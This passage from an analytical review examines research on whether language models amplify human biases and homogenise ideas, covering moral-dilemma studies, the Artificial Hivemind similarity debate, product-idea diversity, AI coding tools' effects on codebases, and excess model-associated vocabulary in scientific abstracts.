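In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji make the strongest version of the claim that models exaggerate bias relative to their training data and the people who produced it. They cite five studies to support this. They argue that because models amplify human bias as well as mirror it, cleaner training data is unlikely to be enough.

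As Roos and colleagues point out, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with real-world statistics. Their study therefore can't show that the model exaggerated biases in its training data, which may already have been just as skewed as the images.

In another cited study, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that the underlying stereotypes were more negative than any that people willingly state today. This baseline has a different problem, because people may also hold views that they don't willingly state. A fair comparison would test people as indirectly as the models were tested. The harm to speakers of the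 dialect is the same whether or not models are more biased than people.

### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people more directly. The researchers gave 22 moral dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In 13 of the dilemmas, a person had to decide whether to act, for example by reporting wrongdoing at work. The models showed a stronger bias toward inaction, known as omission bias, endorsing it more often than people did.

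A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". 404 Media illustrates the difference with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. One version of the question asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on it. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Suppose a model answers "no" to the first version 80% of the time and to the second 40% of the time. It then chooses inaction 80% of the time in the first version and 60% in the second, so it leans towards inaction overall, but the wording alone changes its choice by 20 percentage points.

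Cheung and colleagues tested this with 474 more people and found that most of the models favoured "no". According to 404 Media, the yes–no gap was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. A further experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, again found both biases in the models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the people in that experiment showed neither. If so, the models weren't exaggerating a human tendency in those everyday cases.

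The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. The result is therefore hard to use as evidence that models amplify the bias in human writing, because the base model is the version closest to that writing. Cheung and colleagues conclude that training for chatbot use probably introduced the biases. Perhaps people who rate answers prefer cautious ones, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

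The models were also more altruistic than people in the other nine dilemmas, which set self-interest against the common good. This difference comes at least partly from what developers want from an assistant. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes a bias towards kind and optimistic interpretations to post-training. Translating the prompts into Chinese changed the size of this bias but never its direction. Models told to play malicious characters only partly succeeded.

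### Larger effects than in the original experiments

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews attempts to use models in place of people in many kinds of experiment besides moral dilemmas. In one set of 156 randomly selected studies, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. In this set and another, effects that were larger in people also tended to be larger in models, but the models overestimated the human effects.

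Memorisation of the published studies might explain some of the successes, but it can't easily explain the significant results where people had shown no clear effect, since there was no such finding to memorise. A model may instead infer what an experiment was designed to show and answer accordingly.

Low variety in a model's answers could also make an effect look larger. Psychologists usually divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of answers within the groups. If the averages differ by half a point and the spread is one point, the effect size is 0.5. If a model shows the same half-point difference but only half the spread, the effect size doubles to 1, even though the model hasn't exaggerated the difference between the averages. The repetitive survey answers that Skobelev and colleagues measured suggest this is a real possibility.

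A similar problem affects studies that compare one model with a population. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that models mostly shared people's preferences in driving dilemmas, such as saving more lives, but some held them more uncompromisingly. Suppose 70% of people would swerve and a model always says it would. The model has exaggerated the majority view if it is supposed to represent a population. But each person may also give the same answer whenever asked, in which case the model is no more uncompromising than any one of them.

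Even small changes in format can alter the comparison. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings no longer hold because the presentation of the options had distorted them. As with the captions in image research, the wording of the test had produced part of the apparent bias.

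Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that many biases grow with each generation of models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It tested 45 models for common errors of judgement and found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, depending on the model. Larger models were up to 39.5% less biased, and more detailed prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%. This doesn't refute the claim, because larger models aren't always newer. Rates for models alone also can't show whether people would have been less biased.

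### Biases with no evident source

Some biases have no obvious counterpart in the training data. Laurito and colleagues (2025), cited by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, found that models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models rated their own writing higher than other models' writing, even when human judges considered the texts equally good.

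If the training data contains no such preference, this is neither copying nor exaggeration, because there is no pattern to reproduce or exceed. The bias-amplification measure subtracts the strength of an association in the data from its strength in the output, but here the data may not provide a value to subtract. Treating the missing value as zero would count any new bias as amplification and wrongly suggest that better data could remove it.

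Models' preference for machine-written text may still have a source in their training data. Many companies use model-written answers in post-training, which could teach a model that good answers sound like its own. A model might also favour wording it finds predictable, much as human raters favour the familiar. The preference would then be a side effect of how the model judges text, and machine-written text would benefit because it is more predictable.

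A bias can also form during a task. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a study by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in which models repeatedly chose candidates from invented social groups. The models developed biases even though they can't have learned stereotypes about these groups and the researchers controlled the candidates' actual quality. The study's title attributes the biases to "adaptive exploration", which probably means that early results shaped later choices. If the first candidate from one group happens to do well, a model may keep choosing that group and get no evidence that the others are just as good. Its choices would then become context for later ones, which could compound the bias.

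### When people adopt a model's bias

People who work with a biased model may take on its bias. In a hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), which Marin-Llobet and colleagues summarise, participants chose between job candidates with the help of an AI system that favoured one racial group. When the system was moderately biased, participants matched its preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, so their prior preferences can't explain the result. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious.

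These participants copied the system's bias and showed it at about the same rate as the system did, which spread it to decisions that people were supposed to control. A moderate bias may therefore do more damage than an extreme one, because a human reviewer is less likely to resist it. It is less clear whether moral advice has the same influence. Maier told Dolan that the study of dilemmas had examined only the models' advice, not how people responded to it.

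Marin-Llobet and colleagues expect such decisions to feed back into training data, making each generation of models more biased than the last. The hiring experiment supports one step of that loop, in which a model's bias passes to a person. The earlier experiment with repeated training on generated biographies tested whether bias grows from one model to the next, with mixed results. Neither experiment followed a bias from a model into human decisions and then into a new model.

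## How alike are the ideas that models produce?

Two answers can share hardly any wording and still contain the same idea. If most models settle on the same few ideas, people who ask for a metaphor, a slogan or a new product will get similar suggestions whichever model they use. The lighthouse stories suggested that models do this, but they came from only four models and one kind of request. A much larger study reported the same pattern across dozens of models and many kinds of request, but a detailed reanalysis has since disputed its evidence. Much of the disagreement is about what a similarity score can show.

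### Fifty answers from every model

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The software drew only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, which removes some rare answers. The researchers scored how similar the answers were on a scale where unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical texts score 1.

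In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Changing models added little variety, since answers from two models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

Models also shared wording. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though both come from the same company. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models. These came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model.

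Their main example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers and saw "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

This evidence doesn't depend on any one model, company or kind of request, and anyone can see the shared phrases without relying on a score. If Jiang and colleagues are right, asking several models for ideas adds less variety than people would expect. Developers who train a new model on the output of several older ones would have the same problem.

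### What a similarity score measures

The scores come from an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or embedding. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. Jiang and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers for each text. Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows:

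cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

An embedding reflects a text's subject, language, length and tone as well as its idea. Suppose the request alone determines 70% of every answer's embedding vector (measured by squared length) and the idea determines the rest. Two answers with unrelated ideas would then have a cosine similarity of 0.7. If a third of the pairs were identical and the rest had unrelated ideas, the average would be 0.8, so an average of 0.8 doesn't mean that most pairs express the same idea. To interpret the average, researchers need to know how similar the embeddings of two answers to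 the same request are when their ideas differ.

### The metaphors about time

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They added 11 topics, including love, travel and the internet. They also reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

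The two clusters were partly an effect of how Jiang and colleagues drew the plot. They reduced each answer's embedding from 1,536 numbers to two, keeping only the directions in which the answers differed most. In the new data, those two directions captured 25% to 41% of the variation. Three methods that search for clusters in more of the data all found more than two, and one found 22 to 41 per topic. But these counts don't measure how many ideas there were, because a cluster of embeddings isn't necessarily an idea.

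In a better test, which doesn't use embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each of the 750 new metaphors about time and record what time was compared to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In the original models' answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

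These figures contradict the description of two clusters, but they hardly make the models look more varied. If two of the original answers were drawn at random, both would mention a river about 81% of the time. The collision ratio counts this kind of match. Of the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Most of the rare images came from a few models that offered a list of options, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared as an answer's only metaphor.

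Time was also an unusually favourable example for Jiang and colleagues, because each model's answers about time were more alike, on average, than its answers about any of the other 11 topics. Across all 12 topics, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. That is still repetitive, but much less so than the river answers about time.

### When different ideas score above 0.8

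Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to different requests. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Almost any two answers to the same request would be more alike than such a pair, whether people or models wrote them.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs either by clustering the answers' embeddings, for 50 requests, or by having a language model label the answers, for 15 of those requests. The median similarity was 0.72 for pairs identified by clustering and 0.70 for those identified by labels. Jiang and colleagues had treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and 32% of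 the pairs from clustering and 20% of those from labels scored above that level.

Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so such pairs alone can't account for it. If every pair with the same idea scored above 0.8, 43% to 52% of all pairs would have to share an idea to reach 61.2%. The share would be higher if some pairs with the same idea scored lower.

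This estimate is rough because the two figures aren't fully comparable. The 61.2% is for answers from the same model, while the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of many models. A single model's style could make even its different ideas look alike. Jiang and colleagues also call the 61.2% a share of pairs, but their chart seems to count requests by the average similarity of a model's answers. That could give a quite different number.

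The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, a count that is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the models were indistinguishable, those answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the result for completely distinct models, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 varied writers answering the same request.

Jiang and colleagues collected people's ratings of answers but no answers written by people, so they can't show whether people would give the same ones. The river, for example, is one of the oldest metaphors for time. If most people would also choose it, the models are copying a human habit rather than exaggerating it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers but didn't use the answers, suspecting that models had written most of them. The two studies therefore show that models' answers concentrate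 strongly on some ideas, but not that models are more alike than people on these requests.

### People answering the same requests

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on another set of prompts, using the same embedding model and sampling settings as Jiang and colleagues. The 390 prompts, in 13 languages, came from a public collection with roughly three volunteer-written answers per prompt. Twenty-three open models each answered every prompt 50 times.

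Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, answers from different models 0.750, and repeated answers from one model 0.857. The fairest comparison is between different people and different models. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque.

The human figure also supports Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the original baseline. If answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11 here too, as they did in the original data, then people's answers score 0.55 above that level, and the models' answers, at 0.750, score 0.64 above it. Most of the models' similarity would then come from answering the same prompt, and a smaller part would be specific to models.

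Length may explain some of that excess, since the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between people and a single model, but Davey and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between different models with the shortened answers. The score can also make models look more varied than they are, because incoherent texts don't resemble one another, and some of the smallest models produced incoherent text in languages such as Japanese and Basque.

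Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, reduced the effect of style by using tests with very short answers. They gave 102 people and seven models from different companies standard creativity tests, such as listing uses for a fork. The average distance between answers (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.738 for people and 0.459 for models. When they kept only one-word answers, which have no sentence structure to share, the distances were 0.850 and 0.708, so about half of the gap remained.

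In the same test, five Llama models differed from one another about as much as models from unrelated companies did (0.441 and 0.445). Using models from different companies therefore added almost no variety beyond using different models from one company.

### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) provide the best evidence on ideas, as opposed to wording, in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 separate sessions. They had already excluded 22 people who spent too long away from the survey screen, since those people might have used models to write their answers.

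A language model sorted each idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. For example, a portable set of dumbbells for holidays falls under strength, convenience and traditional equipment. There are 810 possible combinations, and two ideas with the same combination count as alike even if they are worded differently.

The researchers also ran two versions that gave each session a different persona. The personas were well-known fitness entrepreneurs in one version and ordinary characters picked at random in the other, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

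| Source | Different combinations in 990 ideas | Different combinations in ten first ideas | New categories per additional idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 9.0 | 1.02 |
| Model, no persona | 89 | 6.0 | 1.02 |
| Model, entrepreneurs | 164 | 8.5 | 0.99 |
| Model, ordinary personas | 208 | 9.5 | 0.88 |

With no persona, the model behaved much like a single person answering the same survey 99 times. It produced fewer than half as many combinations as people did. Within a session, it moved on to new categories as quickly as a person did, but its sessions started more alike. Ten people usually began with nine different combinations, while ten sessions began with only six.

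Deng and colleagues say this is partly because training pools everyone's knowledge, whereas each person knows only some of it. Pooling alone can't explain it, because a model that accurately reproduced the pooled distribution of people's first ideas would give as much variety as asking randomly chosen people for one first idea each. Something must also have made the common ideas more common, and they suggest post-training as one cause. That would be exaggeration relative to people's ideas, though they don't compare the models' ideas with the training data.

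They also found that embeddings exaggerate the gap between people and the model. The standardised difference was two to three times as large by one embedding measure as by category. Embeddings could also have inflated the gaps that Davey and colleagues and Wenger and Kenett measured. Categories, though, can hide differences between two products of the same general kind. The order of the conditions stayed the same when a different model sorted the ideas and when other models generated them.

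### Getting more variety from the same models

Jiang and colleagues argue that a lasting solution has to come from training, because users shouldn't have to choose special settings to get varied answers. They cite min-p, a sampling method that left most answers very similar even though its developers had presented it as a way to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one unsuccessful sampling method is weak evidence about other methods, especially as human ratings collected by min-p's own developers don't show that it increases variety. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test a change in training. Results from the models trained on survey answers show that such a change can work, but not that it is the only option.

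Schaeffer and colleagues tested five new wordings of the metaphor request. One told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Another told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then do something different. All five made the embeddings more varied by most measures. With the poet prompt, one measure of their spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

The effect on ideas was much less clear. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that embeddings can make different ideas look alike, but they also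 acknowledge that more varied embeddings may reflect new wording without new ideas.

The personas in the fitness study give stronger evidence, because they raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208. GPT-4o could therefore produce a human range of product ideas, though not by default. With personas, however, each session stuck more closely to one theme. Deng and colleagues countered this by having the model write all ten ideas together and then revise them to be bolder and more distinct. In groups of 83, the model with both personas and this revision step produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people.

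A similar revision step didn't help people, whose total was 184. Deng and colleagues conclude that models can move away from their early ideas in a way that people can't. But the instructions differed, because people had to make each idea different from its own first version, which doesn't necessarily make the ten ideas more different from one another.

It is unclear whether newer models produce more varied ideas. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked for ideas for inexpensive products for college students and found that more recent models gave more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Deng and colleagues found that a newer model's first ideas were less varied. Groups of ten first ideas covered 14.3 categories when they came from people, 8.7 when they came from GPT-4o, and only 4.2 when they came from the newer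 GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas fell into nearly the same categories every time. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a trend in one may not hold for the other.

### Better ideas that are more alike

Less varied ideas can still be good ones. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, potential customers were more willing to buy products suggested by GPT-4 than products suggested by people, and GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. Customers were no more willing to buy people's ideas after a model rewrote them in its own style, so better sales writing doesn't explain the difference.

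In an earlier experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found the same trade-off when they compared stories people wrote alone with stories people wrote with help from GPT-4. The assisted stories were more creative but also more alike, according to Wenger and Kenett's summary. Padmakumar and He (2024), whom Schaeffer and colleagues cite, also found that writing with an instruction-tuned model made texts less varied in content.

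When everyone in an experiment uses the same model, some of the similarity in their writing could be specific to that model. Wenger and Kenett found that unrelated models also gave similar answers, which suggests that giving each writer a different model wouldn't restore all the variety. But they tested models alone, and writers may change or reject a model's suggestions.

A company that needs one good product may not care that its competitors are getting similar suggestions, but customers would have less to choose from if all the companies acted on those suggestions. One way to get more varied ideas is to generate far more of them, since each one costs almost nothing. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the range of ideas widened steadily as the number grew from 100 to 1,000, until it was almost as wide as people's, but the model still rarely produced ideas in some areas that people had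 explored.

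## Codebases and published writing after AI tools came into use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers choose a model's input and task. In real projects and journals, many things change at once. A team that adopts a coding tool may also write more code and gain new members, and scientists pick up phrases from one another as well as from chatbots. This makes it easier to show that a pattern became more common after AI tools arrived than to determine whether the models caused the increase.

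### An assistant stuck on the old design

The August 2023 Thoughtworks memo *In-line assistance* draws partly on the experience of a group in Canada that was programming with GitHub Copilot. Copilot apparently searched the files open in the editor for code similar to the programmer's and added it to the prompt, whether it was good or bad. The memo compares the result to a developer who keeps copying the bad examples in a project.

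The tool also caused trouble after a team had improved its code. In the memo's example, a team wants to adopt a new way for the parts of its program to get the other parts they need. The assistant keeps suggesting the old way, which most of the codebase and the open files still use. The memo calls this a "poisoned context" and says that Thoughtworks had no good way to prevent it.

Accurate copying would be enough to cause what the memo describes as amplification. If a team has converted 5 of 100 places to a new design, a tool that copies the project's rate will use the old design in 95% of new code, and the team will have to correct nearly every suggestion. Filtering out faulty code wouldn't help, because the old design may have no fault except that the team has abandoned it. The memo gives no counts, so it can't show whether the tool used the old design at a higher rate than the project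 did.

It also warns that programmers get tired of reviewing suggestions and struggle to think of alternatives once they have seen one. So some of the old code that gets into a project this way comes from human habits as well as from the tool.

### Projects before and after Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened to 806 open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study dated adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and used 1,380 similar projects without such a file for comparison. It estimated how each adopting project would have developed without Cursor, based on the project's own history and the trend in projects that weren't using Cursor at the time. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between projects and changes that affect all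 of them.

The amount of new code jumped in the first month, but the increase was gone after two months. The decline in quality lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%.

A larger program will usually get more warnings even if its code is no worse. When He and colleagues used a second statistical model to follow how size, speed and quality affected one another from month to month, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings beyond the growth in code. That would mean there were more faults in more places, but at about the same rate. Complexity still rose by 9%, which growth alone doesn't explain. But according to the paper, the first model also took the number of lines into account and still found 30% more warnings, so growth may explain less of the rise in warnings than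 the second model suggests.

Changes in the teams are harder to rule out. The researchers controlled for the number of contributors, but a project might adopt Cursor just as it takes on less experienced programmers or begins a hurried rewrite. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings had made at least 80% of the changes, which supports the view that the tool was responsible. Many projects in both groups may have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not with handwritten code. It also can't show whether the extra complexity came from old code in the project, the models' training or what the developers asked for.

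The share of duplicated code, perhaps the most direct sign of copying, rose by 7% after projects adopted Cursor, but the standard error was almost 5 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) reports stronger claims from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. GitClear's study of 211 million lines changed from 2020 to 2024 found signs of declining quality, including duplication, and linked them to AI adoption. However, GitClear has a commercial interest in concern about code quality, and the mix of projects and programmers on GitHub also changed over those years. Its figures are a reason to study duplication further, but they are weak evidence that models caused it.

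### When the organisation does the amplifying

DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build software, claimed in 2025 that AI magnifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. The claim was based on a survey that asked people who work in software about their use of AI, their workplaces and their teams' performance. This kind of amplification can happen without the model copying any patterns.

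Suppose two teams each make 100 changes a month with a tool that gets 10% of them wrong. One team's tests catch nine out of ten faulty changes, and the other team has no tests, so users receive 1 faulty change a month from the first team and 10 from the second. If the tool then lets both teams work twice as fast, users receive 2 and 20. The gap between the teams has doubled, although the tool's error rate is the same and it has learned nothing from either team's code.

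A survey like this can't show whether a model reproduced a pattern from a codebase. It also can't easily separate the effect of AI on good teams from good teams' better choices about how to use it. If DORA is right, though, a team could reduce the damage by improving its tests and reviews, even with the same model.

### Pull requests from agents and from people

Contributors to most shared projects submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people review before adding them to the code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 accepted pull requests that showed signs of a coding agent's involvement with 95,759 that didn't. All came from 391 Java projects that each had both kinds.

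Overall, about 60% of pull requests changed the project's tests, both with and without an agent. But for changes of the same size in the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high with an agent. In a project where 60% of pull requests without an agent change tests, about 71% of those with an agent would.

The overall figures can hide such a difference because some projects use agents more than others. Suppose that people change tests in 70% of pull requests in one project and 40% in another, and that agents do so in 80% and 50%. If the human pull requests are split evenly between the projects but 90% of the agent pull requests are in the second, the totals are 55% for people and 53% for agents. Agents then seem to change tests less often, even though they do so more often in both projects. Anyone who combines projects in this way could wrongly attribute the effect of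 the project mix to the model.

Pull requests involving an agent added tests more often than human ones but modified and deleted them less often. Adding tests without revising old ones could let old patterns accumulate, especially since poor test designs usually date from a test's first version and are rarely removed. But Milanese and colleagues found only borderline differences in signs of poor test design, and these differences disappeared when they examined individual tests. Some pull requests counted as human may have involved agents that left no trace.

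Agents may reduce some insecure coding habits. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from 2024 and 2025, covering five commercial agents and a matched human comparison group. The odds that new code contained a sign of a security weakness were 37% lower for the agents, mainly because they less often wrote passwords into the code or used commands that run text as code. Programmers hear many warnings about both practices, and post-training may have taught models to avoid them. However, the 37% figure combines agents that differed in quality, and automatic scans don't test whether an attack would work.

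Agents can also fail to copy existing code when they should. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues (2026) on a Python project where agents often missed chances to reuse code. An agent that sees only part of a large project might rewrite code that the project already has. If that happens, reviewers' comments pointing agents to existing code should become more common as projects get larger. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that these comments did become more common in larger projects, but for both agent and human pull requests, with no reliable difference between the groups. More than half of the comments in the agent group were on pull requests that developers had opened under their own accounts, and those developers may have supplied what the agent missed.

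### Popular libraries and outdated functions

A new project has little code to copy, so a model's choices there depend more on its training. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight older models 525 Python tasks without naming a library (a collection of ready-made code) to use. In up to 45% of cases, the models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, when the reference solution did not. The main prompt told them to use an external library, which could have encouraged this, but other wordings gave similar results.

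The models also started new projects where speed or control over memory mattered, such as a trading platform. They used Python in 58% of cases, although it is usually a poor choice for these projects, and never used Rust, which is designed for this kind of work. When the models were asked to recommend languages and libraries, their rankings only weakly matched what they used. Similarly, the agents in the earlier experiments could identify security flaws in code they had just written.

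In Twist and colleagues' study, every model chose the same library, SQLAlchemy, in at least 99% of its attempts to start a database project. Copying could explain this only if nearly all similar projects in the training data also used SQLAlchemy, which nobody checked. This is stronger evidence of exaggeration than the number of libraries each model used. Twist and colleagues consider the models' choices narrow because each model used only 32 to 39 of the thousands of libraries available, but the reference solutions used only 34. The models did, however, have three attempts at each task, which gave them more chances to use different libraries.

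Training data can also pass on poor style. Ghosh Paul and colleagues found that Java programs from four older models had 63% more code smells, or signs of poor design, than reference solutions from textbooks and highly rated answers on a programming site. Those solutions are probably better than average human code, so the gap doesn't show that the models amplified the smells in their training data. The paper describes an experiment by Xue and colleagues in which cleaning up a set of Python training examples reduced the smells in two fine-tuned models' output by about 80%. In another experiment, by Feischl and Kern, models that translated programs between languages produced the smells typical of the new language instead of carrying over those of the original, so patterns learned in training can affect a model's output more than the code it is given.

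Outdated functions are a simpler case. A paper by He and colleagues lists them among the known faults of model-written code. For example, the data library pandas removed its `append` method for tables in 2023, but years of older tutorials still use it, and a model that copies them accurately can recommend it. An agent that runs its code will get an error and can correct the mistake, but if an outdated function still works, there is no error to prompt a correction. New projects that use it could then become training data for later models. Twist and colleagues warn of a similar cycle for popular libraries, though they didn't test it.

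### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence on published prose. It adapts the idea of excess deaths, which compares the deaths during a pandemic with the number expected without it. For each word in 15.1 million abstracts, the study extends the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of abstracts that would contain the word in 2024, then compares this with the actual share.

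"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. "Potential" was already common, so it rose by a smaller factor, but it appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. New research topics probably don't explain these increases. During the COVID pandemic, nearly all the words that appeared more often than expected were about the subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 379 of the 454 such words were related to style, and most of those were verbs.

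If an extra 5.2% of abstracts contain "potential" because of models, people must have used models on at least 5.2% of abstracts. Many model-edited abstracts won't contain that word, so the researchers counted abstracts with at least one word from a larger set. One set of 291 rare words and another of ten common ones gave almost the same results, averaging 13.5%. The same approach gave 15.3% for civil engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025, according to *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026).

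### From 13.5% to 89%

Two of the same researchers, working with a new colleague, have since shown that such figures were much too low. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), they write the share of texts that contain a marker word as

q = (1 − β)h + βL

Here β is the share of texts that a model helped to write, q is the word's observed rate across all texts, h is its expected rate in texts written without a model, and L is its rate in texts written with one. Rearranging gives β = (q − h)/(L − h). Nobody knows L, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. The old method would give the difference, 17%. The new method divides that difference by 67%, the share of abstracts expected not to contain the word,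 and so puts β at 25% or more.

With a large enough set of marker words, almost every model-edited text contains at least one, so L is close to 1 and the minimum can be treated as an estimate of the actual share. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of a model's help. A single edited paragraph may be enough for a full paper to be counted as showing such signs. In passages of 255 words, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for descriptions of methods.

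These estimates depend heavily on what people would have written without models. In one analysis, 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed set, and the researchers estimate from this that models helped with 68% of papers in 2025. Their estimate implies that about 84% of the 2025 papers would have contained one of those words without models. If people's own writing had changed enough to make that 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%. Still, in a mid-2025 survey, more than 70% of respondents said they used models for help with writing, so the high estimates are plausible.

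The rise of "delves" also helps to show how strongly models favour the word. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped to write 31% of abstracts in 2024. If everyone else used "delves" as often as before, it must have been about 88 times as common as expected in the abstracts that models worked on to bring its overall rate to 28 times the expected one. This is an exaggeration relative to earlier scientific writing, but it doesn't show how common the word was in the models' training data.

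### "Delve" fell but "underscore" kept rising

Some of the words became rarer after they became notorious. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, counted 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI and found that 30 became less common in 2025. The table shows, for some of the words, the percentage of articles that contained each one.

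| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| meticulously | 0.3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| crucial | 29.8 | 41.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| underscores | 0.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| enhance | 28.1 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |

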